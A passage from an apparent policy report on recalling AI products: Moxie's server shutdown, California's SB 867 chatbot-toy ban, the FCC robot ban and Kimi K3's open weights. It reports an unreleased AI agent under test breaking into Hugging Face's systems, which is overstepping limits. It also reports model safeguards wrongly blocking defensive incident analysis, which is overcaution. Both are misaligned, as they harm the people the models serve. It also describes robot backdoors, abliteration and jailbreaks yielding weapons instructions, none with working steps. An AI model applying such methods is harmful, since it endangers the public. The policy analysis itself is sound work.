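Manufacturers can make a stolen switch less useful to a thief by limiting what it does. If a remote command can only bring a robot to a safe halt, a thief who obtains it cannot steer the robot or spy through it. This limit would help a good deal with vacuums, but less with buses or delivery robots, since halting thousands of them at once could block a city's roads. Requiring several people to approve any command to the whole fleet would guard against a single stolen password, but would cause some delay in an emergency.

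### When the maker closes its servers

Some devices stop working without a recall order because the company that runs their servers has gone out of business. Moxie, a $799 companion robot for children made by the American company Embodied, relied on AI models in the cloud to hold a conversation. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round collapsed, and warned customers that Moxie would stop working. Some parents posted videos of their children crying.

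For a family with a Moxie, this was much like a recall without a refund, although no regulator had found a defect and Embodied had not set out to disable the robots. The children's distress suggests that a deliberate recall of companion robots could be unpopular, even if there were good safety reasons for it.

Embodied then offered a last update that let owners connect Moxie to their own server, running free software called OpenMoxie. This was good for the families, and there was no safety reason to object. It also meant that those robots could keep working after Embodied closed. If a dangerous fault were found in them now, there would be no manufacturer to carry out a recall and no company server to send out a repair.

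New devices may depend less on their makers' servers than Moxie did. Becher reports that chips small enough for pocket-sized devices can now run AI models locally, which gives faster answers and keeps more of the user's data private. A robot with such a chip could keep working for years after its maker closed, with any faults that remained after its last update.

A remote recall works only if the device is connected, it accepts updates and its maker still exists. A regulator could check the first two conditions before a product goes on sale, and could require the maker to arrange for another organisation to take over updates if the maker goes out of business. That organisation would have the same power over the fleet and need the same protection against theft. Without a working remote update, a recall depends on owners responding to a letter. Nearly four in ten American owners of recalled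 cars have not responded more than a year after the repair became available.

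## Stopping sales early: California's ban on chatbot toys

A government can avoid much of the trouble of a recall by banning a product before many people own it. California tried this on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 867, a four-year ban on toys that contain AI companions. State senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, calls it the first law of its kind in the United States.

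The ban is meant to keep children safe, not to keep AI under human control. Newsom signed the bill as part of a package of 13 meant to protect young people from harmful technology, according to The Straits Times' *California enacts new curbs on social media for children*. The ban still directly limits the distribution of small AI devices, and it comes while the market for them is young.

### What the law bans

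From 1 January 2027, nobody may "manufacture, sell, or exchange" a toy that includes a companion chatbot, keep one in order to sell it, or offer one to a retailer. The ban expires on 1 January 2031. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a *toy* as a physical product designed, marketed or made for children under 16 to play with.

A *companion chatbot* is an AI system that holds a conversation in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by seeming human and sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. There are three exceptions:

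- bots used only for customer service, research and similar business purposes
- video game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that do not sustain a relationship or tend to provoke an emotional response.

The law relies on private lawsuits. Anyone injured by a violation can seek a court order to stop it, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026). The California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy, but legislators did not add that condition.

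Legislators changed the age limit twice. The bill that Padilla introduced in January covered toys for children aged 12 or younger, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill prohibiting sale of toys with companion chatbots (SB 867) was introduced* (2026). An amendment in February extended it to toys for anyone under 18, and the Assembly lowered the limit to under 16 over the summer. The Assembly passed the final version on 31 August by 74 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026), and the Senate accepted it the same day by 39 to 0.

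### The toy tests

The main product evidence came from *Toyland Report 2025* (2025), an annual survey by the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. PIRG bought four AI toys, but one, a plastic robot called Robot MINI, couldn't stay online long enough to work. The other three were Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy; Miko 3, a small wheeled robot; and Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to the AI model of that name.

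The researchers asked each toy about guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. Grok refused to answer most of these questions, though it suggested looking for plastic bags in a kitchen drawer. Miko 3 named likely places to find plastic bags and matches, even with the user's age set to five. Kumma said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and explained how to strike a match.

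In short conversations, all three toys tended to deflect questions about sex and drugs. When the researchers talked to them for between ten minutes and an hour, Grok and Miko 3 still did fairly well, but Kumma explained sexual practices in detail and brought up others that the researchers had not mentioned.

The evidence was slightly overstated when it reached the Senate. CALPIRG, PIRG's Californian partner, wrote that all three toys would tell a child where to find dangerous objects, "including knives and matches", according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026). In PIRG's own tests, only Kumma gave a location for knives, and Grok did not give a location for either knives or matches.

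The tests show what these toys can say, but not how often a child would hear it. The testers were adults, and a young child is unlikely to spend half an hour steering a conversation with a toy bear towards sex. It is much easier to imagine one asking where to find matches. The committees also considered the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, but those teenagers were using ordinary chatbot services, which SB 867 does not ban.

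There is less evidence on whether children become too attached to AI toys, although this danger best fits the definition of a companion chatbot. Researchers at the University of Cambridge watched young children play with Gabbo, a toy from the company that makes Grok. One girl told Gabbo she loved it, and a boy called it his friend, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026). Children say such things to ordinary teddy bears too, so these remarks alone are weak evidence of harm.

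The definition may also exclude toys that give children dangerous information. In PIRG's tests, Miko 3 mostly forgot each question as soon as it had answered. A manufacturer could argue that such a toy can't sustain a relationship and is legal, even if it tells a five-year-old where the matches are. A court might disagree, since Miko 3 also presented itself as a child's best friend.

### How OpenAI cut off the Kumma bear

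Kumma ran by default on GPT-4o, a model hosted by OpenAI. Within days of PIRG's report in November 2025, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. OpenAI confirmed this in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy withdrew Kumma and its other AI toys from sale for a safety audit. No regulator had ordered the suspension or the withdrawal.

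By the end of the month, Kumma was back on FoloToy's website at the same price. The company now listed the toy's chatbot as coming from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese firm ByteDance, according to The Star's *AI teddy bear back on the market* (2025). OpenAI may later have restored FoloToy's access, but neither company answered when Futurism asked.

OpenAI could cut off its model without finding the bears, just as Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 without finding its users. But OpenAI had no power over the bears themselves, and FoloToy needed only another supplier. Kumma's owners could already choose between models through a web page. Kumma was running a model from the French company Mistral when it gave the instructions for striking a match that the Assembly committee quoted at length, so OpenAI's suspension would not have prevented that answer.

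A supplier has more influence when many toymakers depend on it. PIRG found more than 20 toys running on OpenAI's models, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* (2026). PIRG also built simulated teddy bear chatbots on three major AI platforms in under 15 minutes each, with hardly any vetting. If that is typical, suppliers can mostly punish a careless toymaker only after someone else has caught it, and the toymaker can then switch to another supplier.

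FoloToy had more control over its toy bear Kumma than OpenAI did. In *Building AI Toys for Families*, FoloToy explains that it tightened the rules on what its toys may discuss and applied them through its own servers. PIRG retested the bear and found it "better behaved".

If the bear had run its model on an internal chip, OpenAI's suspension would not have stopped the bears already sold from talking, and FoloToy's new rules would not have reached any that stayed offline. SB 867 does not distinguish between toys that run a model locally and toys that connect to one over the internet. The ban matters more for the local ones, because the sale may be the last point at which anyone can stop them.

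### The argument over a pause

Children Now, the Californian advocacy group sponsoring the bill, argues in *SB 867* (2026) that a single flaw could affect millions of children at once, especially because updates can change a toy's behaviour after a family has bought it. Existing toy rules deal with choking and toxic substances, and the group wants four years to modernise them before AI toys become common.

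Updates can spread repairs as well as flaws, and Kumma's improvement took weeks, not four years. R.J. Cross, who worked on PIRG's tests, regards inappropriate answers as fixable but also worries about toys that work too well and become a child's best friend. An update can't easily undo the effects of years of such a friendship, so the case for acting early is stronger for that risk.

A pause may not produce the missing knowledge. Researchers can't observe the long-term effects of a toy that children don't have, so they will need to study families who already own one or live in other states. California is also acting slightly later than the argument assumes. Miko claims to have sold more than 700,000 robots, and campaigners counted over 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site this autumn, though these are small numbers for the toy industry.

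The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, opposed the bill in testimony published as *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026). It argued that a pause only postpones the problem, and that legislators in 2031 will be no closer to rules than they are now. The text of SB 867 gives this objection some support. It doesn't require any agency to write standards, commission research or report back, and if legislators do nothing, the toys become legal again when the pause ends.

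But California has related rules in another law, SB 1119, which Newsom signed on the same day. From July 2027 it requires companies that offer companion chatbots for children to have procedures for users at risk of self-harm, and independent child-safety audits begin in 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children’s Online Privacy Laws* (2026). If those rules also cover chatbots in toys, as seems likely, California will have two years' experience of the audits before the toys can go back on sale. The Reason Foundation was writing in March, before either bill had passed.

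Its objection about careful manufacturers is harder to answer. A toy with good filters and parental controls is as illegal as one with none, so a company gains nothing in California by making its toy safer. National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety* (2026) also reads the law as letting a manufacturer comply only by removing the companion features, however many safeguards it adds.

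Even without a ban, bad publicity seems to influence manufacturers that care about it. PIRG tested seven toys in 2026 and found that Kumma and Miko 3 had improved, and parents could now switch off Miko 3's chatbot. However, another toy, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* (2026).

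The Reason Foundation also warned that the law would restrict Californian companies while foreign ones carried on. As written, the sales ban treats both alike, and only the ban on manufacturing applies specifically to companies that build toys in California. But the sales ban may be harder to enforce against foreign sellers. Kumma ships from China, and American customs officers face about four million small parcels a day, far more than they can inspect. A parent could also find it difficult to sue an obscure overseas seller, so the companies that obey may well be the more careful ones.

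The complaint that the ban covers educational products was strongest against the under-18 version, which the foundation feared would include tutoring tools. The lower age limit reduces this problem somewhat. The law doesn't cover a tutor that isn't designed or marketed for play, but it probably covers a robot that teaches English through games and remembers its pupil, because it has no exception for education. PIRG itself cites a study in which a chatbot improved primary school pupils' results in English as a foreign language, although the chatbot was used in a classroom and was not in a toy.

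A rule allowing sales after an independent safety test would meet most of these objections. Amazon has adopted something similar. Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay in late November to stop selling the toys, and that Amazon had removed products from eight brands by early December. Brands now need Amazon's approval to sell AI toys, but campaigners complain that they don't know how it will decide.

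For now, a strict test might keep nearly as many toys off the market as a ban. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, tested five toys sold on Amazon and failed all of them, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon pulls most children's AI toys and tightens rules for sellers*. As toys improve, however, a good one could pass a test in 2028 but would have to wait until 2031 under SB 867. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends partly on how much children would have gained from the toy in the meantime.

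### What stays legal

SB 867 bans the sale and manufacture of chatbot toys but not their use. Families can keep the toys they have, and companies can keep running the servers behind them. Nobody has to notify owners, offer refunds or switch anything off, although the campaigners have asked Amazon and eBay to contact past buyers. A child in California may also play with a toy that a relative bought in Nevada. Selling a used toy at a garage sale appears to be illegal, since the ban applies to any person, not only businesses.

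The ban covers only toys, so a child can still talk to a chatbot on a phone, tablet or laptop, subject to California's separate rules for chatbot companies. AI companions for adults also remain on sale. A determined ten-year-old may therefore lose little access to AI. The ban probably has more effect on younger children, such as a three-year-old who can't yet type.

The largest gap may be software added after the sale. A company could sell an ordinary talking bear in 2027 and offer a companion chatbot as a free download a month later. The toy didn't include a chatbot when the family bought it, and the law does not clearly treat an update as a sale. A court might rule against an obvious attempt to evade the ban this way, but a regulator inspecting toys in stores would not find a chatbot in the bear.

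## Stopping new models only: the US ban on foreign-made mobile robots

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, barred new models of most foreign-made mobile robots from the American market. People can keep the robots they own, as with California's ban on chatbot toys, and shops can keep selling older models. Manufacturers can send updates to both until at least 1 January 2029.

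The government's stated aims were to protect national security and supply chains, not to keep AI under human control. The ban still restricts the distribution of AI machines more broadly than California's because it covers everything from humanoids to robot vacuums.

### How the ban works

The FCC keeps a *Covered List* of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. It can't add to the list on its own initiative and must include whatever the security agencies tell it to, according to a fact sheet from the FCC (2026). The robot ban took effect in three steps:

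1. On 27 July a group of officials convened by the White House sent the FCC a formal determination that foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" pose such a risk.
2. The next day the FCC added these devices to the list.
3. Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import, advertise or sell them in the United States. The FCC can't authorise listed equipment, so a new model can't legally go on sale.

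At first the list named only particular companies, such as the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei. Since December 2025 the FCC has also listed four categories of foreign-made product: drones, home routers, robots, and power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. The manufacturer's nationality makes no difference, so the ban applies to a robot that an American company builds in Germany.

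### Which robots it covers

The law firm Steptoe sets out the definition in *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. An advanced robotic device must meet all of these conditions:

- It is a mobile machine that can travel or navigate on the ground.
- It works at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, by following commands, responding to its sensors, or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.
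- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings and a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, which Bluetooth can provide.
- It has software that controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote operation. The software can run on the robot or elsewhere, and includes AI model weights.

Robot dogs, delivery robots, warehouse robots, robot vacuums and robot lawn mowers can all meet these conditions. The definition excludes connected cars, trains, drones (which have their own entry on the list), underwater vehicles, medical devices such as powered wheelchairs, and robots fixed in one place, such as factory arms.

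A robot doesn't have to be very autonomous to fall under the ban. The ban can cover a machine that a person steers remotely all day, but not a highly autonomous machine with no network connection, even though the autonomous one would be much harder to recall.

The ban doesn't cover a robot that counts as American under a test taken from government purchasing rules. The manufacturer must build it in the United States, and American components must account for more than 65% of the cost of all its components, or 75% from 2029. A robot assembled in Ohio from $10,000 worth of parts counts as foreign if the company buys $4,000 worth of them abroad. Parts from allied countries don't count toward the American share, according to the law firm Sidley in *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

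Mass-market products may be exempt from the components test. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* notes that the purchasing rules waive it for goods sold off the shelf, which could let a company build vacuums in the US entirely from foreign parts. However, the FCC's own guidance requires robots to pass the test.

This test doesn't cover where engineers designed the robot or who wrote its software, a strange omission in a measure against hacking. A robot built in Texas from American parts could run Chinese software and still escape the ban.

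### Exemptions from the Department of War

A company whose robot counts as foreign has until 1 January 2028 to apply to the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, for *conditional approval*. The application must identify everyone who owns at least 5% of the company, the origin of the software and every component, and whoever is responsible for updates. It must also include a timetable for moving production to the United States, with planned investment and hiring.

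The Swedish lawn mower manufacturer Husqvarna and the Indian warehouse robot company ANSCER received the first two approvals in September, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*. Neither approval has an expiry date, but both companies must keep to their plans for American production. Five more robot companies, four American and one South Korean, had received approval by late October, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). The components test is probably hard to pass, since even American companies need exemptions.

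Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026) reports that by late November the government had approved 71 companies across the four categories and cut the average review from 40 days to 24. The companies have promised $4.4 billion of investment and 4,700 American jobs. These figures measure the policy's success at attracting factories but provide little information about security. Twenty-four days seems a short time to search a robot's software thoroughly for hidden weaknesses.

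### The evidence on hacking and remote access

The officials gave two reasons for the ban. Dependence on foreign robots could let a supplier disrupt the American economy, and hostile actors could take control of networked robots or use them to spy on people.

They supported the second reason with three incidents, which National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* describes. One was the flaw in DJI's robot vacuums that had exposed thousands of homes. The other two involved walking robots:

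- In April 2025 a report identified a possible *backdoor*, a hidden means of access, in foreign-made robot dogs. It offered remote use of the cameras and full control of the robot, and the manufacturer may have installed it before sale.
- In September 2025 an exploit, which reportedly worked on robots from the Chinese company Unitree, let an attacker take over one robot and search for others nearby. This raised the possibility of an attack that spreads from robot to robot.

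In *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), robotics adviser Robert Little says researchers found some Unitree models sending data to servers in China without their owners' knowledge.

These findings show that outsiders could take over some of the robots, but not that the Chinese government has ever done so. Some also reflect worse on the manufacturer than others. Companies can leave security flaws in their products by accident, and American companies often do, so the vacuum incident and the September exploit support security standards for all robots at least as well as they support a ban on foreign ones. A deliberate backdoor or secret data transfer would be better evidence for singling out particular manufacturers.

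Little argues that the ban should be wider because the Chinese government has authority over every company operating in China, so Unitree's competitors would pose the same risk if only Unitree were banned. That might justify a ban on Chinese robots, but it doesn't explain why a Swedish lawn mower needs approval from the Department of War. Concern about supply chains is a better explanation, since any foreign factory can stop deliveries.

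The ban also exempts robots that federal agencies buy, which is surprising if the main worry is espionage. But other rules already limit what the military can buy, and in July the House of Representatives passed a further ban on military purchases of humanoids from China and other adversaries, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

### Why existing robots can still get updates

Since December 2025, a rule has barred manufacturers from making even minor changes to listed equipment, including security patches. Listing the robots would therefore have blocked patches for those already in use, including models that the FCC had authorised years earlier. The FCC's engineering office suspended the rule for robot software on the day of the ban, as it explains in *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026). The same waiver for foreign-made drones had taken 30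 days.

The office's reason was the "continued safe operation" of existing models. A robot that can't be updated keeps running with every flaw that hackers know about or later discover. DJI fixed a flaw in its vacuums by remote update. If the rule had applied to that update, American owners would have had to unplug their vacuums or live with the flaw.

As with Oslo's Chinese-made bus, the connection used to repair a robot could also be used to attack it. Minor updates generally require no filing with the FCC, so the government may never see them. The officials warned of both outside hackers and foreign governments, but the waiver makes sense mainly if they think hackers are the more immediate danger to existing robots.

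The waiver doesn't cover hardware. A manufacturer can keep producing an older model, but each robot must be identical to the version the FCC authorised, even if a part becomes unavailable. In October the FCC made its first exception for robots, giving Intel a year to change the hardware of automated vehicles already working in its factories, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). The FCC kept the nature of the changes confidential.

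The FCC has said less about why it spared existing robots, beyond explaining that a listing applies only to new models. The practical reasons are obvious, since a recall would have required officials to trace vacuums in private homes, and owners who had bought them legally would have expected compensation. But the FCC also lets companies import unlimited numbers of older models, so if those models have the weaknesses that the officials described, more vulnerable robots can still enter American homes.

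### What happened with drones

The FCC had listed foreign-made drones and their critical components on 22 December 2025, citing surveillance, possible attacks and damage to the American drone industry. The listing did not cover existing models or drones that people already owned, according to an earlier FCC fact sheet (2025).

By then many public services depended on Chinese drones. *U.S. restrictions on Chinese drones are leaving police departments in the lurch* (Diaz, 2026) reports an estimate by the head of the Law Enforcement Drone Association that 80% to 90% of American police agencies with drones use ones made by DJI. A DJI Matrice 400 costs about $10,500, compared with $21,000 for an American alternative, so a department replacing ten drones would pay an extra $105,000. Sparing existing drones avoided an immediate crisis, because grounding them would have left most police drone programmes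 with nothing to fly. Departments will still face the higher prices as their drones wear out.

The ban seems to have reduced sales as well as blocking new models. Tom's Hardware reports that since December, Chinese exports of civilian drones to the US have been 60% to 70% lower than a year earlier, though the drop may have other causes, such as buyers stocking up before the ban. DJI, which is suing the FCC, says the agency has blocked 25 product launches planned for 2026 and revoked the authorisations of 14 existing products. The ban's effect on prices will now be harder to measure because President Trump announced tariffs of up to 100% on some foreign drones in August, according to Mondaq's *FCC Leads Expanding Federal Restrictions On Foreign Drones*.

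The protection for older models may not last. In October 2025 the FCC created a procedure for ending sales of equipment it had already authorised. It first used this procedure in June 2026, against older equipment from companies such as Huawei. It allowed only ten days between publishing the order and enforcing it, because it said a longer delay would encourage importers to rush in more equipment. A government that announces a ban well in advance could likewise increase the number of machines in use that it is worried about.

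In July the FCC (2026) proposed using the procedure against "military-grade" foreign drones. The category includes drones that weigh at least 55 pounds, spray crops, carry thermal cameras or use laser sensors to measure distance. The ban would take effect about 180 days after the proposal's publication in August, which leaves importers plenty of time to stock up. Owners could keep flying their drones, but DJI warns that they might eventually be unable to get spare parts, according to *FCC moves to ban LiDAR-equipped foreign drones from US* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). A sales ban can therefore reduce the number of drones in use without a recall, but only over several years.

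The proposal drew more than 3,800 comments, according to Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones While Clearing The Airspace* (2026). Nearly all opposed it, though people who rely on a product are especially likely to comment on a plan to ban it. The law firm Akin warns in *Foreign-Produced Power Inverters And Advanced Robotic Devices Added To FCC's Covered List* that the FCC could later use the same procedure to end sales of older robots.

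### Who gains and who loses

China dominates the production of humanoid robots, with about 85% of the global market by Barclays' estimate (Ford 2026, *US bans Chinese and foreign-made humanoid robots*). The Chinese companies Unitree and AGIBOT each shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025. But most Chinese humanoid companies had not yet entered the American market, Rueben Scriven of the research firm Interact Analysis told Demaitre. The ban therefore came early enough to prevent a large installed base of humanoids from forming, though it came too late to do this for robot vacuums.

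Evan Beard, who runs the American manufacturer Standard Bots, welcomed the ban and said that foreign subsidies must not do to robotics what they did to the solar industry. His company, which raised $200 million in June to expand production in the US, stands to gain from the ban. Beijing accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies, according to RTHK (2026).

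Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, expects the ban to slow American research in the short term, because startups and laboratories will lose access to new low-cost Chinese robots before comparable Western ones exist. The FCC has also proposed letting a company import only 40 foreign robots for research and development, down from 4,000, according to National Law Review. Forty might be enough for a laboratory but probably not for a company testing a large fleet.

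Stieler also doubts that excluding competitors will create an American industry. After years of restrictions on Chinese drones, the US still has no competitive mass-market manufacturer of consumer drones, and Skydio, the best-known American drone company, left that market in 2023. Skydio has since committed $3.5 billion to American manufacturing, so the drone ban may still lead to more factories, though not necessarily to cheap consumer drones. American robot manufacturers would still need Chinese parts. China produces more than 90% of the world's rare-earth permanent magnets, which robots use in their motors, and could restrict exports in response.

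Further restrictions may follow. On 28 October Trump declared that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, and ordered negotiations with trading partners. Officials must report on the talks by about 26 April 2027, and tariffs or quotas could come afterwards, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026).

### Foreign control and human control

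The ban guards against foreign companies controlling robots, but it doesn't ensure that humans can control them. It doesn't require an American-made humanoid to have an off switch or a way to receive a recall command. A new Chinese model can't go on sale without approval, even if its owner can stop it instantly. The ban also doesn't limit the total number of robots. If it succeeds as industrial policy, American factories will make the robots that the country would otherwise have imported.

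The ban could still make a future recall easier. An American regulator or court can put far more pressure on a manufacturer in Ohio than on one in Hangzhou, where Chinese law might forbid the company to cooperate. XAG, a Chinese drone manufacturer, told the FCC in May that it needed to check with Beijing before answering two of the agency's questions, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026).

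## Weights anyone can download: Kimi K3 and the American debate

On 27 July 2026, the day before the FCC barred new foreign-made robots, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its largest model, Kimi K3. K3 needed no FCC authorisation and didn't have to pass through customs, and no company or government can now take back downloaded copies.

American officials were already considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, mainly because they feared Chinese influence and suspected Chinese companies of copying American technology. Keeping AI under human control was at most a secondary aim. But any restriction, whatever its aim, would have to deal with the fact that there is no central way to shut down copies of the model that people have downloaded.

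### Eleven days as a hosted model

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Until then, people could use it only through Moonshot's platform. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). The files take up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, as Graham and Xu report in *Kimi’s Tightrope*. Somebody with a one-gigabit connection could download them in about three and a half hours.

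K3's weights alone would fill the memory of about 20 H100 chips, so few households could run it, though a university or a medium-sized company could. Many smaller open-weight models fit on a single graphics card.

During those eleven days, Moonshot could have withdrawn K3 as easily as Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 in June. If a tester had found a serious danger on 20 July, Moonshot could have kept the weights private and continued offering the model with extra safeguards. Since 27 July it has controlled only the copies on its own servers.

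Moonshot had commercial reasons to publish the weights. Graham and Xu write that its first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, but its later open models won it a following among American programmers. Moonshot also has too few chips to serve everyone, and had to pause new sign-ups after announcing K3. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own hardware.

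A White House official accused Moonshot of building K3 with banned Nvidia chips and by *distillation*, training one model on the answers of another. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan's *White House* (2026). GZERO Media reports that Moonshot denied distilling American models and that several AI researchers doubted the accusation was technically plausible. Proof of either charge might justify penalties against Moonshot, but it would not retrieve the weights people have already downloaded.

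### What publication makes irreversible

People copy open-weight models and build new ones from them. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, and about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Qwen, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A fault in the original may carry over to the models built from it, which can have different names and owners. The American company Anysphere built the main model for its coding tool, Cursor, on one from Moonshot. Two House committee chairmen found that Chinese open-weight models are already common in the American economy but that much of their use is hard to track, according to a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). To recall a model, a government would first have to find out who was using it.

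Users can also remove a model's safeguards. One technique, *abliteration*, alters the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The Financial Times has also tested safeguard removal, which can take only minutes, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, though this does not show that its instructions would have worked.

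Hosted models have weak safeguards as well, as Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 showed, but their developers can update them for everyone. Anthropic added a classifier, and every customer got it when the model returned. The security company Mindgard spent a week jailbreaking an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, until it produced bomb-making instructions and a recipe for sarin. Mindgard says it told Moonshot and got no reply. Even if Moonshot had fixed the problem at once, it could only have corrected its own service and offered a new download, and people seeking such instructions would presumably have kept using the old version.

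A developer also cannot see what people do with the copies. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It could do so because those users sent their requests to a system it oversees. If they had run K3 on their own machines, Moonshot would have had no accounts to ban.

This loss of control also benefits users, because Moonshot can't switch K3 off either. A company that runs K3 on its own servers has no remote connection to worry about, unlike Oslo's transport operator with its Chinese-made bus. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026), a law professor at Fordham University, accepts this but argues that users may still become dependent on China because they will want the next release. Sharma thinks this dependence is shallow for now, since a government ministry can still change to an American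 model fairly easily.

### How far open models lag behind

If the best closed models are well ahead of downloadable ones, governments can learn about a new danger from the closed models before anyone can download a model that poses it. The length of that lead roughly measures how much warning governments get.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up slightly from the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch combines the results of many tests of ability into one score. For each day in the period, it takes the best open model then available and finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date.

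The result depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Epoch's scores are uncertain by several points, so the two models may be equally good. Epoch counts an open model as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated repetitions of the scoring. If Epoch required a higher actual score, the average lag would be six months.

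Even six months may be an underestimate. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Epoch also can't score models that the leading companies haven't released.

American government evaluators have found somewhat longer lags. In May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it found the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, released about six months earlier, The National Law Review reports. K3 may be closer, since it was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard ahead of Fable 5. But Moonshot says K3 trails the best American models. For cybersecurity, Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of a few months, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei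 doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

Claude Mythos 5 was released in June 2026. With a lag of four to eight months, a downloadable model with the same hacking skills would appear between October 2026 and February 2027. This is only a rough guide, because a model can catch up in general ability before it catches up in hacking, or the reverse. But it suggests that vetting the users of a hosted model gives defenders months rather than years to repair their systems.

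### The July letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July, while the administration was considering sanctions and other restrictions, a group of technology companies published a letter defending open-weight models. It had over 20 signatories that day and soon more than 70, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. By September, more than 230 companies and organisations had signed. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

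The signatories concede the main point about recall. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), says that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But the signatories oppose prohibition, arguing that open models spread the benefits of AI more widely, let many researchers look for flaws, and give customers an alternative to a few providers that could each fail.

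Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a few days later in a post the company published. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said Anthropic had never sought to ban open weights. He worries about models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that have serious alignment problems, meaning they may pursue aims their developers did not intend. He argued that open models may be riskier in these respects because they are hard to monitor or withdraw. He therefore wants governments to require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

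Neither side wants to ban all open weights, so they agree on more than the public quarrel suggested. They disagree mainly about whether wide access to a powerful model helps defenders more than attackers, and about how much evidence of harm a government should have before it steps in.

#### Whether defenders need open models

An incident at Hugging Face the same month gave the signatories a good example. An unreleased OpenAI agent that was supposed to be undergoing a test broke into Hugging Face's systems. When the company tried to analyse the attack with Claude Opus and Fable, their safeguards misclassified the work as hacking and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. One was GLM-5.2, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary reposted by ChinaTechNews.com.

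Anthropic's verification programme for defenders might now prevent a repeat. But a company has to apply before it needs the help, and Anthropic can refuse. Some companies also won't send sensitive data to an outside provider during an attack. Defenders therefore have a use for models they can run themselves. The incident supports keeping models like GLM-5.2 available, but it is weak evidence about how to treat a future model that could do much more harm.

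Amodei's best counterexample is biology. A software company can often fix a flaw within days and send the fix to its customers. But if a model helped somebody make a pandemic virus, defenders would need to develop, manufacture and distribute vaccines, which Amodei expects to take years even in the best case. Giving both sides the same model would then help the attacker far more than the defenders. He admits this is a worry and not an established fact, and wants tests to settle it.

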